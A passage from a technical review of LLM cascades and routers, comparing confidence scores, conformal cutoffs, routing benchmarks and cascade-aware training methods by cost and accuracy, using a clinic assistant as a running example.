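In Ahuja's example, the small model is right on 60% of queries, the large model is wrong on 5%, and the operator tolerates 2 points of extra error. With a perfect score, the cascade escalates only queries that the small model gets wrong, and it has to escalate 34.7% of all queries to bring the error rate down to 7%. With a useless score, it has to escalate 94.3%. So no score can make the cascade cheaper than using the large model alone if the small model costs more than about 65% as much as the large one, and even a useless score is enough if it costs less than about 5.7% as much. Between those limits, whether the cascade saves money depends on how good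 the score is.

This test is easy to pass. If the clinic's small model costs 1 and its large model 20, then $\kappa=0.05$ and even random escalation passes, but it saves less than 1%. The condition is more useful for deciding how much to spend on a better score. Measuring agreement among ten samples raises $\kappa$ to 0.5. Even if agreement separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly, the cascade would cost about 85% as much as the large model alone. A cascade that scored a single answer and escalated 60% of queries would cost 65% as much. At these prices, using more than 13 samples per question would make the cascade cost more than the large model alone, however good the score is.

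The calculation changes if the clinic already owns the hardware, because an extra run of the small model then costs almost nothing. Ahuja points out that some threshold always saves money in this case, and the quality of the confidence score determines how many queries stay local.

Ahuja assumes that the large model has the same error rate on whichever queries it receives. If all of its mistakes fell on queries that the small model also got wrong, the cascade in the example would have to escalate 37.7% of queries even with a perfect score, and the limit on the small model's cost would drop from 65% to 62%. Shared errors therefore make the condition stricter, but only slightly when the large model is this accurate.

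### Promising an error rate

A threshold of 0.8 doesn't guarantee a clinic any particular error rate. In *Conformal Cascade*, Dou, Lian and Li (2026) set the cut-off with conformal prediction, a statistical method that produces a set of candidate answers with a known chance of containing the correct one. They draw 16 answers from the model for each multiple-choice question. On questions with known answers, they record how often the correct answer appears among the 16, then find a frequency that it reaches on, say, 90% of the questions, with a small correction for sample size. For a new question, every option that reaches this frequency goes into the set. If the set contains exactly one option, the cascade returns that option. Otherwise, the cascade defers.

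Suppose the 16 samples contain ten As, four Bs, one C and one D. With a cut-off at half the samples, the set is {A} and the small model answers. With a cut-off at a fifth, the set is {A, B} and the question goes to the large model. A stricter error target lowers the cut-off, which puts more answers into the set, so the small model defers more often.

This rule is still a threshold on agreement. When the cut-off is above half the samples, at most one option can reach it, so the rule defers exactly when agreement is below the cut-off. When the cut-off is below half, the rule also requires the runner-up to miss it. The novelty is in how the cut-off is derived from the error target.

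The guarantee assumes that new questions are exchangeable with the labelled ones, meaning that every ordering of the combined questions is equally likely. If each model's set misses the correct answer with probability at most $\alpha$, then a cascade of $K$ models returns a wrong answer from a single-member set on at most a fraction $K\alpha$ of all queries. A clinic with two models and a 5% target would set $\alpha$ to 2.5%. If the clinic starts serving a different group of patients, the bound no longer applies.

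The guarantee limits errors as a share of all queries, so the error rate among the questions the small model answers can be much higher. At $\alpha=10\%$, the small Llama model answered only 22% of the questions in the medical exam set MedMCQA itself. The guarantee would still allow its wrong answers to make up 10% of all questions, which is a selective risk of 45%. The guarantee doesn't hold if the large model's set has several members or none, because the cascade then returns the most frequent answer anyway. On the ten-option test MMLU-Pro, the small Llama model answered no questions itself at this setting. Its median set contained all ten options, so it was certain to include the right answer but didn't help choose it.

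On eight benchmarks with the Llama pair, the final sets missed the correct answer on at most 13.0% of questions at $\alpha=10\%$, within the two-model bound of 20%. Dou and colleagues also compared the conformal cascade's accuracy with that of random deferral and simple thresholds on agreement and entropy, across 72 combinations of model family and benchmark. The conformal cascade was more accurate in 49, tied in 6 and less accurate in 17, with differences from +4.6 to −4.5 points. The comparison used the settings that scored best on the test data, chosen from 15 for the conformal cascade and 12 for the alternatives, so small leads may be due to chance.

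Some of those leads also come from cascades that cost more than the large model alone. Dou and colleagues set the large model's cost at 2.7 times the small one's, so the small model has to answer more than 37% of questions for the cascade to save anything. On MMLU at $\alpha=10\%$, the small Llama model answered 31%. The cascade reached 75.1% accuracy at a cost of 2.86 per question, compared with 74.8% at 2.70 for the large model alone.

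### Scores for open-ended text

Conformal cascades need a fixed list of possible answers, and Dou and colleagues leave free text to later work. The first scores for text came from token probabilities. In 2024, Neha Gupta and colleagues extended Chow's rule to generated text, using the sum, the average or a chosen quantile of the tokens' log-probabilities. Quantiles are useful because an average can hide a low-probability token. Nine tokens with probability 0.99 and one with 0.3 have nearly the same average log-probability as ten tokens with 0.88, but the token with 0.3 may be a drug dose. These scores are now the standard baseline.

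*Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades* (Soiffer, Kolawole and Smith, 2025) measures agreement between different small models instead. Typically three of them answer the same query, and a similarity measure compares every pair of replies. Some measures count shared words, while others use a neural network to compare meanings. The reply with the highest average similarity to the others becomes the candidate answer, and the cascade returns it if that similarity is above the threshold. Otherwise the query goes to a large model, Llama 3.1-70B. The method needs no training and no access to token probabilities.

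The table compares results when each cascade uses 40% of the large model's computation. Higher is better, and each task has its own scale.

| Task | Semantic agreement | Token probabilities | Large model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD) | 0.843 | 0.823 | 0.827 |
| News summaries | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.267 |
| French–English translation | 0.747 | 0.744 | 0.747 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.750 | 0.776 | 0.807 |

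Outside reading comprehension, agreement among the small models is only slightly better than token probabilities for deciding when to defer, and on trivia it is worse. Trivia answers are one to three tokens long and most of the small models were poor at the task, so they often disagreed whether or not one of them was right.

The comparison also mixes two effects, because picking the best of three replies improves both the answers the cascade keeps and its choice of what to defer. Soiffer and colleagues separated the two in a simpler test on German–French translation. When the cascade did not defer, it returned the reply of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. It used a weaker 0.5-billion-parameter model only to check whether the two replies agreed. Averaged over deferral rates, quality was 0.631 with agreement as the deferral score, 0.626 with the best token-probability score and 0.613 with random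 deferral. Even a weaker model's reply therefore contains some information about when to defer.

Agreement in meaning is a risky measure when one detail matters. "Take 200 mg twice a day" and "Take 800 mg twice a day" share five of their six words, so a measure based on word overlap would rate them as similar. Soiffer and colleagues expect the same weakness with code, where a tiny difference can break a program.

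### Asking the model how sure it is

Using a model's stated confidence avoids having to run several models. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* tests this approach on 2,100 scoring decisions from Khan Academy, an education platform. In each case, a small model read a student's conversation with a chatbot about a maths problem and decided whether the student had met one criterion. Three experts had also judged each case, and their majority vote counted as correct. The model gave a short reason, then its verdict, then the probability from 0 to 100 that the verdict was right. If that probability was below a threshold, the decision went to a large model from the same company.

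The small models differed greatly in how useful their stated confidence was. Its AUROC was 0.857 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.757 for GPT-5.4-nano, and 0.678 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Gemini gave only three different confidence values across all its decisions, and they were nearly always close to 100. The table reports agreement as kappa.

| Pair | Small model alone | Cascade | Large model alone | Share escalated | Cost saved |
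|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.783 | 0.802 | 0.819 | 7% | 76% |
| GPT | 0.677 | 0.763 | 0.770 | 47% | 49% |
| Gemini | 0.740 | 0.783 | 0.810 | 13% | 81% |

The study concludes that the quality of the confidence signal decides whether a cascade works. It treats the Gemini pair as the failure because its cascade was measurably worse than its large model. This seems too harsh. The Gemini cascade closed about 60% of the gap between its two models by escalating 13% of decisions, whereas random escalation at that rate would have closed roughly 13% of the gap. The Claude cascade, which had the best signal, closed about half of its gap. Three pairs are too few to separate the effect of the signal from the effects of the models' accuracies and the chosen thresholds.

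The results also show a version of the noisy-label problem. Haiku's stated confidence averaged 0.91 when the experts were unanimous and 0.83 when they split two to one, so a threshold tends to escalate the contested decisions. Even a good large model may not match the majority vote on these. The AUROC of Haiku's confidence fell from 0.876 on unanimous decisions to 0.620 on split ones.

Comparing each cascade only with its own large model also leaves out a better option. Haiku alone scored higher than the GPT cascade and cost \$1.64 per 1,000 decisions, compared with about \$3.50 for the cascade.

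## Can a router pick the right model from the query alone?

A router has to choose a model from the query alone. It usually estimates $\hat p_m(x)$, the probability that model $m$ would answer query $x$ correctly, subtracts a weighted price, and takes the highest score:

$$\hat m(x)=\arg\max_m\;\big[\hat p_m(x)-\lambda\,c_m(x)\big]$$

Here $c_m(x)$ is the expected price of running model $m$ on the query, and $\lambda$ sets how much correctness a unit of money is worth. Suppose the clinic's small model costs 1, its large model costs 20, and $\lambda$ is 0.01. For "Are you open on Saturday?" the router predicts 0.95 for the small model and 0.97 for the large one. This gives scores of 0.94 and 0.77, so the small model answers. For the ibuprofen question it predicts 0.50 and 0.85, which gives scores of 0.49 and 0.65, so the large model answers.

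This is the optimal rule for choosing among answerers, with estimates in place of the true probabilities. Dekoninck and colleagues also prove that this rule is optimal, and add that the router may have to break ties at random to use exactly its budget.

### Training the predictor

Engineers usually run every model on thousands of queries with known answers and mark each model's answer right or wrong. A network called an encoder turns each query into an embedding, and a small classifier learns to predict from it whether each model will answer correctly, with one output per model. A nearest-neighbour router instead finds the training queries with the most similar embeddings and estimates each model's chance of answering correctly as its success rate on those queries. If the small model got 12 of the 20 nearest queries right and the large model got 17, the estimates are 0.6 and 0.85.

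Open-ended replies are harder to mark. *RouteLLM* (Ong, Almahairi and colleagues, 2024) instead trained routers on human preferences, mainly votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two anonymous models. One version scores the strong and weak models on each query, $s_L(x)$ and $s_S(x)$, and estimates the chance that a person would prefer the strong model's reply as $\sigma(s_L(x)-s_S(x))$. A difference of 1.1 corresponds to a 75% chance. The query goes to the strong model if this chance exceeds a threshold, which the operator can raise to save money. Votes don't require a reference answer, but voters may well prefer a fluent reply that contains a factual error, such as the wrong dose of a drug.

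Other routers from 2023 and 2024 predicted how difficult a query was, or learned embeddings that placed each query near the models that could answer it. Their designers usually compared each router with a few rivals and used different benchmarks and models from one another, so it was hard to tell whether routers were getting better.

### The routing plateau

*The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 routing methods on the same five benchmarks, using six encoders and pools of 9 to 112 language models. In the main comparison, price had no weight, so each router only had to pick a model that would answer correctly.

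The top five methods differed in accuracy by 0.22 percentage points on average, and none of the pairwise tests among them found a significant difference. Zooter, a router from 2023, had the highest average accuracy at 77.01%, followed by nearest-neighbour lookup at 76.95%. Lu and colleagues place nearest neighbours in the top two on all five benchmarks, although their results for one benchmark put two methods ahead of it by 0.02 points. HybridLLM, a 2024 design for choosing between two models, averaged only 66.12%. On every benchmark, at least half of the combinations of method and encoder came close to the best score, but even the best combinations were 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle, which picks a correct model whenever there is one. Giving price some weight didn't separate the leading methods either.

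Lu and colleagues think that routers mostly learn which models are good overall, and very little about which model will succeed on a particular query. Hard queries, which only a few models in the pool answer correctly, made up 8.5% to 43.2% of each benchmark but accounted for 53.3% to 80.7% of the gap between the routers and the oracle. This is partly true by definition, since any method is more likely to pick a wrong model when most of the models are wrong. Better evidence is that the routers picked each model about as often on hard queries as on all queries and strongly favoured the model that was best overall, whereas correct answers to the hard queries were spread much more evenly across the pool.

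Training a classifier didn't help to pick the right model from the query alone. On the hard queries of Nine-by-30k, a benchmark that Lu and colleagues built from nine models' answers, nearest neighbours picked a correct model 34.0% of the time, and the median trained router did 0.7 points worse.

Two leading routers can choose different models for as many as 70% of queries, but the median difference in accuracy between pairs of routers was only 0.3 to 0.6 points. When they do choose differently, usually both models are right or both are wrong. When only one model is right, each router is about equally likely to have chosen it.

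A lack of training data could be the explanation, so Lu and colleagues increased the training set from 23,027 queries to 302,371. They also tripled the size of the encoder and trained it together with the router instead of leaving it fixed. The table shows the average accuracy of eight routers.

| Change | Accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.14% | |
| Larger encoder | 68.27% | 0.13 |
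| Trained encoder | 68.56% | 0.42 |
| More data | 68.61% | 0.47 |
| More data and trained encoder | 69.33% | 1.19 |
| All three | 69.38% | 1.24 |

All three changes together closed about 9% of the gap to the oracle, reaching 69.38%. Nearest-neighbour lookup reached the same score with the extra data and the larger encoder but no training.

### Routing by topic

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouterBench*, found a similar plateau with other models and tasks. One part of their benchmark has 20 small models of about 7 billion parameters and 15 datasets that range from competition mathematics to recognising emotions in dialogue. Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, quote these averages from it:

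| How the model is chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| At random | 48.79% |
| RouterDC | 61.33% |
| Best single model for everything | 68.01% |
| GraphRouter | 70.29% |
| EmbedLLM | 71.24% |
| MODEL-SAT | 71.88% |
| Avengers | 71.94% |
| Best model for each dataset | 73.10% |
| Oracle | 91.64% |

The scores of two routers, MODEL-SAT and Avengers, differ by 0.06 points, although MODEL-SAT has about 14 billion trainable parameters and Avengers trains no network. Avengers sorts the query embeddings into 64 clusters and looks up which model did best in each cluster.

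Choosing the best model for each dataset beats every router, even though this rule uses nothing about a query except which dataset it came from. Avengers gained 3.93 points over the best single model, which is 77% of the gain from the per-dataset rule but only 17% of the oracle's gain. Li and colleagues conclude that routers may mostly be recognising broad subjects, such as mathematics or code. Swapping the encoder for a much weaker one made no significant difference, as one would expect if only the subject matters. On the 410 test queries that at most three models got right, Avengers picked a correct model 24.6% of the time. A random choice would be correct at most 15% of the time, so the routers do learn something about these queries, though not much.

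Recognising the subject can still save a lot of money when prices differ. The other part of the benchmark has 13 large models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The best routers were up to 4% more accurate than GPT-5, the strongest single model, or matched its accuracy at up to 31.7% lower cost. Several other routers did not match GPT-5's accuracy at any cost. The commercial router from OpenRouter, which resells access to many models, was 24.7% less accurate than GPT-5, even though it could choose GPT-5.

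### How much of the gap is attainable?

The oracle gap is a poor measure of how much better routers could become, because the oracle uses the outcomes. Let $R_m$ be 1 if model $m$ answers correctly and 0 otherwise, and let $Z$ be everything the router can observe before choosing. The oracle's accuracy and the best possible router's accuracy are

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_m R_m\big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\max_m \mathbb{E}[R_m\mid Z]\big].$$

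Suppose two models each have a 50% chance of getting any question right, independently, and nothing in the question indicates which one will succeed. At least one is right 75% of the time, so the oracle scores 75%, while every router scores 50%. No amount of training data would narrow this 25-point gap.

Shihab and colleagues measured how far trained routers close the gap between the best single model and the oracle. They used eight models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and 200 to 300 questions from each of four benchmarks. The oracle beat the best single model by 9.7 to 30.7 points. The strongest router beat that model by 1.4 to 2.6 points, or 7.5% to 14.4% of the gap. On MMLU, the best single model scored 60.7%, the best router 63.0% and the oracle 91.3%.

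With so few questions, even those small gains are uncertain. After correcting for the choice of the best of eleven policies, the 95% confidence interval for the gain on MMLU runs from 0 to 17.5 points. The data don't confirm that any router in the group beats the best single model, but they don't rule out a large improvement either. Shihab and colleagues caution that a router's failure shows the limits of that kind of router, and that a better one might find information in the query that the others missed.

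Guessing probably accounts for some of the gap. Three of the four benchmarks use questions with four options. If eight models guess independently on a question that none of them can answer, at least one is right 90% of the time, and the question counts as correct in the oracle's score. Real models often make the same wrong guess, so the true figure is lower, but a larger pool still raises the oracle's score even if the added models know nothing new.

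Lu and colleagues checked for luck by drawing ten answers from each model on Nine-by-30k and counting a model as right only if most were correct. The oracle's accuracy fell from 82.7% to 81.7%, so random variation between samples explains little of the gap. A model that makes the same lucky guess ten times would still be counted as right.

It is useful for a clinic to know how much a particular signal can improve routing. If the signal takes only a few values, such as "prescription", "appointment" and "symptoms", the clinic can find the best model for each value on one set of marked questions and measure the gain on another. That gain is the most any router using only those labels could achieve, so it is a better target than the oracle.

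### Looking at an answer before choosing again

If the query doesn't contain enough information to pick the right model, running a model might reveal it. Dekoninck and colleagues combine routing and cascading in a method they call cascade routing. It can start with any model and, based on the answer, either stop or run any other model.

At each step, the system scores every set of models that includes those it has already run. The score is the expected quality of the best answer in the set minus the weighted price of the whole set. The system picks the set with the highest score and stops if every model in it has already run. Otherwise, it runs the cheapest remaining model in the set, updates its estimates and repeats.

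Suppose a question in the clinic has estimates of 0.75 for the small model and 0.90 for the large one, with the same prices and $\lambda$ as before. The small model alone scores 0.74, the large model alone 0.70, and both together about 0.69, so the small model runs first. Its answer contains several low-probability tokens, which lowers the small model's estimate to 0.40 and the large model's to 0.80. Stopping scores 0.39 and continuing scores 0.59, so the large model runs too. A confidence threshold would probably have made the same choice. But if both estimates had dropped to 0.40, cascade routing would have stopped, whereas a threshold would still have run the large model.

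How much this helps depends on what can be learned from the first answer. Dekoninck and colleagues tested ten systems on real software bugs from SWE-Bench, assuming that the benchmark's own tests could be run on each attempted fix. Averaged over budgets, cascade routing scored 54.1%, compared with 40.5% for a router and 38.5% for a threshold cascade. The router did no better than mixing the models at random. A real team rarely has a complete set of tests before it fixes a bug, so cascade routing would probably score lower in practice.

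The opposite happened with specialist models for mathematics and code. The router's inputs included the benchmark each query came from, which was nearly all the information needed to pick the right model. The router and cascade routing both scored 58.2%.

Most text tasks have neither a test suite nor such a clear division of labour. When Dekoninck and colleagues estimated quality from token probabilities on multiple-choice and reasoning questions, cascade routing beat the alternatives by at most 1.2 points.

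### Learning the stopping decision

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLCascadeRouter* that predicting quality is the wrong training target, because a more accurate prediction can lead to a worse decision. Suppose the true value of continuing is 0.10 and the true value of stopping is 0. A predictor that estimates these values as −0.10 and 0 has a total squared error of 0.04 and makes the router stop when it should continue. A predictor that estimates them as 0.25 and 0.15 has a larger error, 0.045, but the router correctly continues.

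Their system learns the decision directly by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward. After each answer, the network can stop or call any model it hasn't used yet, up to three calls in all. The reward for each call is the change in

$$\alpha\,\hat P+(1-\alpha)\,\hat C,$$

where $\hat P$ is the quality of the latest answer, $\hat C$ is the share of the maximum cost not yet spent, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. The rewards add up to the value of the final result, so the network trains on a version of team utility. Like FrugalGPT's cascade, this is a post-hoc rule.

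Huang and colleagues report that RLCascadeRouter averaged 68.81% accuracy on LLMRouterBench's 13 large models with $\alpha=1$, where the reward ignores cost. (The ten benchmark scores they give average 69.1%, so there is an error somewhere.) Avengers-Pro, a clustering router that takes price into account, scored 67.84%, and GPT-5 alone scored 65.12%. RLCascadeRouter cost 33% more than Avengers-Pro at this setting. A cheaper setting looks more useful, since it reached 67.29% while costing about a fifth less than Avengers-Pro and about a third less than GPT-5.

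In one experiment, Huang and colleagues compared training for the whole system with using a threshold. They kept the learned choice of models but replaced the learned stopping decision with a quality estimate and a threshold.

| Weight on quality ($\alpha$) | Learned stopping | Cost | Threshold | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 68.81% | 180.22 | 67.70% | 135.76 |
| 0.5 | 61.91% | 28.06 | 61.23% | 27.43 |
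| 0.2 | 58.02% | 10.13 | 58.02% | 10.13 |

At $\alpha=0.5$, learned stopping scores about 0.7 points higher and costs 2% more, a modest advantage that appears real. At $\alpha=1$, it scores 1.1 points higher but costs 33% more, and a threshold tuned to the same cost might have closed some of that gap. At $\alpha=0.2$, both versions always stop after one model, so this setting can't be used to compare them.

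These gains come from a single random split of the data, and some of the test sets are tiny. The network also receives a label for the dataset each query came from, which a patient's message would not have. On the small-model benchmark, the label alone gave a 5-point gain over the best single model, so it may explain part of the network's lead over routers that don't receive it.

Trained routers also have trouble when models are replaced. Huang and colleagues replaced the three most frequently used models and gave the network only written descriptions of the new ones. It scored 54.0%, compared with 60.6% for a network trained with the new models.

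### The GPT-5 router

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025 as a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chose between them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the router considered the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools, and explicit requests, such as to think hard. OpenAI continued to train the router on how often users switched models, which responses they preferred, and measured correctness.

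Real queries provide data on when users switch models at no extra cost, without the need to run every model on every training question. But this data only reflects problems that users notice. A patient who gets a confident, wrong answer about ibuprofen has no reason to switch, while one who waits a long time for a correct answer might. A router trained on switches could therefore learn to avoid delays more readily than mistakes.

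In December 2025, OpenAI removed automatic routing from its Free and Go plans, so users got the fast model unless they selected the reasoning model themselves. Wired reported that the router had raised the share of free users who used reasoning models from under 1% to 7%, and that, according to an unnamed source, it had reduced the number of daily ChatGPT users. Reasoning models are slower and cost OpenAI more to run, so the change doesn't show that the router chose badly. It may have sent the right questions to the reasoning model and still lost users who didn't want to wait.

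## Does it help to train the small model for the cascade?

Thresholds and routers leave the small model unchanged, but engineers can also train it for its role in the cascade. This may help by changing which queries the model answers correctly, or by making its confidence a better guide to which of its answers are right.

Suppose the clinic's assistant receives 100 questions, and the small model would get 70 of them right. The assistant keeps the small model's 70 most confident answers, 60 of which are right, and defers the other 30 questions to the large model, which gets 24 right. The clinic therefore sends out 84 right answers. Training that corrects five of the kept answers raises the total to 89. Training can also raise it to 89 without changing any answers, if it changes the small model's confidence so that the assistant keeps five more right answers and defers five more wrong ones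 (assuming the large model still gets 24 out of 30).

The small model's accuracy at full coverage, when it answers every question itself, distinguishes the two effects. This accuracy rises to 75% if training corrects answers and stays at 70% if training only improves the confidence score. It may also fall without harming the cascade if the model gets worse only on questions it defers. That would be a problem for the clinic only if it later wanted to defer fewer questions.

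### Gatekeeper

Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What I Don't Know*, introduced Gatekeeper, a loss that aims mainly at the confidence score. They start from a small model that has already had ordinary training on the task, and train it again on examples with known answers. At each token of the reference answer, they check whether the model's most probable token is the correct one. If it is, cross-entropy raises its probability further. If it isn't, the loss pushes all the probabilities towards being equal. For one answer, the loss is

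$$L=\alpha\sum_{t:\,\hat y_t=y_t}-\log p_t(y_t)\;+\;(1-\alpha)\sum_{t:\,\hat y_t\neq y_t}\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,\mathcal U)$$

where $p_t$ is the model's distribution over possible tokens at position $t$, $y_t$ the correct token, $\hat y_t$ the most probable one, and $\mathcal U$ the uniform distribution, which gives every token the same probability. The weight $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. KL divergence measures how far $p_t$ is from uniform. On a question with four options, a model that gives 0.6 to a wrong option and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 to the rest has a divergence of 0.30, which falls to 0 when every option has 0.25.

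After this training, the cascade applies an ordinary threshold to a score. For text, the score is the entropy of the token probabilities, averaged over the answer. Entropy is highest when the probabilities are equal, so the cascade defers when the average is above the threshold.

The second term of the loss contains no information about which token is correct, so where the model is wrong, it learns to be unsure instead of learning the right answer. The push toward uncertainty is also weakest on the most confident mistakes, which are the ones a threshold is most likely to let through. In the four-option example, the slope of the divergence with respect to the wrong option's score is 0.35. If the model gives that option a probability of 0.99 and splits the rest evenly, the slope is only 0.06.

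Gatekeeper also trains the score on whether the small model is correct, not on how much deferring would help, so the cascade still defers questions that both models get wrong. The exact-match problem returns with free text, since the loss trains the model to be unsure of "Better not" when the reference reply is "No".

### What "deferral performance" measures

Rabanser and colleagues judge a cascade by how much it gains over random deferral, as a share of what an ideal rule would gain:

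$$s_d=\frac{\int_0^1\big(\text{acc}_{\text{real}}(r)-\text{acc}_{\text{rand}}(r)\big)\,dr}{\int_0^1\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ideal}}(r)-\text{acc}_{\text{rand}}(r)\big)\,dr}$$

Here $r$ is the share of queries that the cascade defers, and the three accuracies are those of the real cascade, random deferral and the ideal rule. They call $s_d$ deferral performance. It is 0 for a rule no better than random deferral and 1 for the ideal rule. The ideal rule defers the small model's mistakes before any other queries, and once it has deferred all of them, the cascade has the large model's accuracy.

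That ideal assumes that the small model makes every mistake the large model makes. If the models' accuracies are $a_S$ and $a_L$, the denominator is $a_S(a_L-a_S)/2$. For models that are right on 70% and 85% of queries, this is 5.25 percentage points. But a real cascade can do better when the small model is sometimes right where the large one is wrong. In the earlier example with these accuracies, the average gain was 6.3 points, which is a deferral performance of 1.2.

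A more serious problem is that the measure compares each small model with its own starting point. Suppose the 70% model has a deferral performance of 0.5, and its cascade answers 80.1% of queries correctly, averaged over all deferral rates. If training lowers the small model's accuracy to 50% but raises its deferral performance to 0.8, that average falls to 74.5%. The cascade is then worse for the clinic overall, even though its deferral performance has risen by more than half.

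### Gatekeeper's results

For language models, Rabanser and colleagues used Gemma 2B as the small model and Gemma 7B as the large one. They first fine-tuned both models normally on each dataset, then trained the small one with Gatekeeper on the same examples. Using the same entropy score, Gatekeeper improved deferral performance over ordinary fine-tuning alone by a factor of 7 on ARC-easy and 10 on ARC-challenge, two sets of multiple-choice science questions. Two prompts, one telling the model to respond with low confidence when uncertain and the other telling it to answer "N", did not reliably help.

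These factors are large partly because the baseline was poor. If the tuned models scored at most 1, the untuned ones scored at most about 0.14 and 0.10, which is close to random deferral. Untuned confidence scores from other small language models have often been much better.

Small values of $\alpha$, which put most of the weight on making wrong answers uncertain, improved deferral performance the most but lowered the small model's accuracy at full coverage. Large values preserved accuracy but barely improved the confidence score. Rabanser and colleagues describe the small model as unlearning difficult queries in favour of easier ones. The gain on ARC therefore came with a loss of accuracy, which the factors of 7 and 10 don't measure.

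In the free-text test, PaliGemma models wrote captions for images, and Gemini judged whether each caption meant the same as a reference caption. The score was the probability Gemini gave to "same" over "different". Smaller values of $\alpha$ strengthened the correlation between this score and the captioning model's confidence, and improved deferral. Captions are a sentence or less, so the result is weak evidence about longer text such as a letter to a patient. Rabanser and colleagues also caution that Gemini can misjudge captions.

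These comparisons didn't require tuning a threshold, because deferral performance averages over all deferral rates. The choice of baseline is weaker, since Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly compare Gatekeeper with a single untuned model. A stricter test would compare Gatekeeper with a separate score trained on the outputs of a frozen small model, an approach that can't lower the small model's accuracy.

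### Gatekeeper with a fixed threshold and damaged inputs

Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026), in *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, show how the trade can affect a working cascade. They trained image classifiers with Gatekeeper on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and deferred whenever the small model's confidence was below 0.7.

| System | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 deferral performance | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 deferral performance |
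|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone, untuned | 75.2% | 0.674 | 35.7% | 0.496 |
| Cascade, $\alpha=0.1$ | 58.4% | 0.861 | 68.7% | 0.986 |
| Cascade, $\alpha=0.5$ | 90.0% | 0.743 | 72.9% | 0.748 |
| Cascade, $\alpha=0.9$ | 92.2% | 0.686 | 74.4% | 0.667 |
| Large model alone | 94.1% | – | 77.1% | – |

On both datasets, the cascade with the best deferral performance had the lowest accuracy of the three. On CIFAR-10 it was less accurate than the untuned small model alone, although it could defer to a network that was right 94% of the time. It must have kept many of its small model's wrong answers because their confidence was above 0.7. A higher threshold would have deferred more of them, so some of the lost accuracy comes from using one threshold for models whose confidence scores have different scales.

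Mitra and colleagues then damaged the test images with noise, blur, simulated weather and digital faults such as compression. They used the $\alpha=0.9$ cascades, which had the best accuracy on clean images. Under noise, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 92% to between 58% and 38%, depending on severity. With mild noise, the large model was still right on 84% of images and the small one on 67%, so deferring would have helped, but the small model's confidence had become a poor signal of when to defer. On CIFAR-100, severe noise reduced both models' accuracy to below 10%, so no deferral rule could have made the cascade accurate.

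When images got worse gradually over 30 frames, the cascade deferred less often. On CIFAR-10, the deferral rate fell from 50.5% to between 34% and 39%, while accuracy fell to between 80% and 85%. The predictions also changed less from frame to frame, so an operator who watched only for erratic output would have thought the cascade was doing well.

A language model cascade might fail similarly on misspelt or garbled messages, but Mitra and colleagues didn't test one. They also don't report accuracy for a cascade built on the untuned small model, so their results don't show whether Gatekeeper makes a cascade more fragile than a plain threshold does. Their energy estimates also call for caution, because they put the CIFAR-100 cascade's emissions at a tenth of the large model's, which is hard to reconcile with the cascade sending 79% of clean images to that model.

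### Cascade-aware training

An earlier method was meant to improve both the small model's answers and its confidence score. In *Cascade-Aware Training of Language Models*, Wang, Augenstein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small model with ordinary cross-entropy but skipped every token that neither the small model nor the large one predicted correctly. Suppose the reference reply is "Avoid ibuprofen with ramipril", and treat each word as a token. The small model predicts "Avoid" and "with", only the large model predicts "ibuprofen", and neither predicts "ramipril". Training then uses the first three words and ignores the last. The large model stays fixed, and the cascade defers to it when the small model's average log-probability is low.

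A small model has limited capacity, so cascade-aware training tries not to use it on tokens that even the large model can't predict. The small model still trains on the tokens that only the large model gets right, so the two models aren't dividing the labour. Mozannar and Sontag's team training did the opposite and dropped the label wherever the expert was right. Cascade-aware training is closer to removing noise from the training data, and Wang and colleagues describe it as a kind of data filtering.

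They tested it on more than 60 tasks with two of Google's PaLM-2 models, Gecko and Otter. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, the cascade was about 2 points more accurate than one with an ordinarily fine-tuned small model for the same amount of computation. The reduction in computation at equal accuracy is less clear. The paper's text gives 13% at 87% accuracy, while a caption gives 50% at 86%. On translation, the gain was mainly in the small model itself, whose output shared more words and phrases with the reference translations even when it deferred nothing. The cascade's advantage at higher deferral rates was smaller than on SuperGLUE.

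Wang and colleagues split a cascade's accuracy into the part from queries the small model kept and the part from queries it deferred. On SuperGLUE, the large model contributed about the same with either version of the small model, so the improvement came from the kept queries. On MultiRC, a reading task, the newly trained small model answered more questions correctly even when it deferred nothing. On ReCoRD, another reading task, the two small models were about equally accurate when they deferred nothing, and the gap appeared only once the cascade began to defer, so the benefit came from a better choice of which answers to keep.

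Accuracy at full coverage did not clearly fall on average, but it fell on some tasks. Wang and colleagues suggest that the filter removes more tokens from difficult tasks, so the small model learns less from them. A clinic whose hardest questions are also its most important would want to check accuracy on those questions separately.

The threshold baseline was reasonable, since the curves cover every threshold and Wang and colleagues tried six ways of combining token probabilities before choosing the average. They also compared their method with a post-hoc rule, in which a network uses the token probabilities of an unchanged small model to decide when to defer. This rule was about as good as a threshold on classification and much worse on translation. However, they had adapted it from an image method by padding each list of probabilities with zeros to 2,048 entries, so it was not a strong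 baseline. Distillation, in which the small model also learns to match the large model's token probabilities, was a better one. It reduced the advantage of cascade-aware training, and on translation it removed much of that advantage.

### Joint training on top of frozen language models

Neither method trains the deferral rule itself. In *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification*, Liu and colleagues train the rule and the classifiers together and compare the result with separately trained systems. They sum the classifiers' losses, weighting each by the probability that the cascade stops at that classifier, and add a penalty for reaching it. Each classifier therefore learns mainly from the questions it will have to answer.

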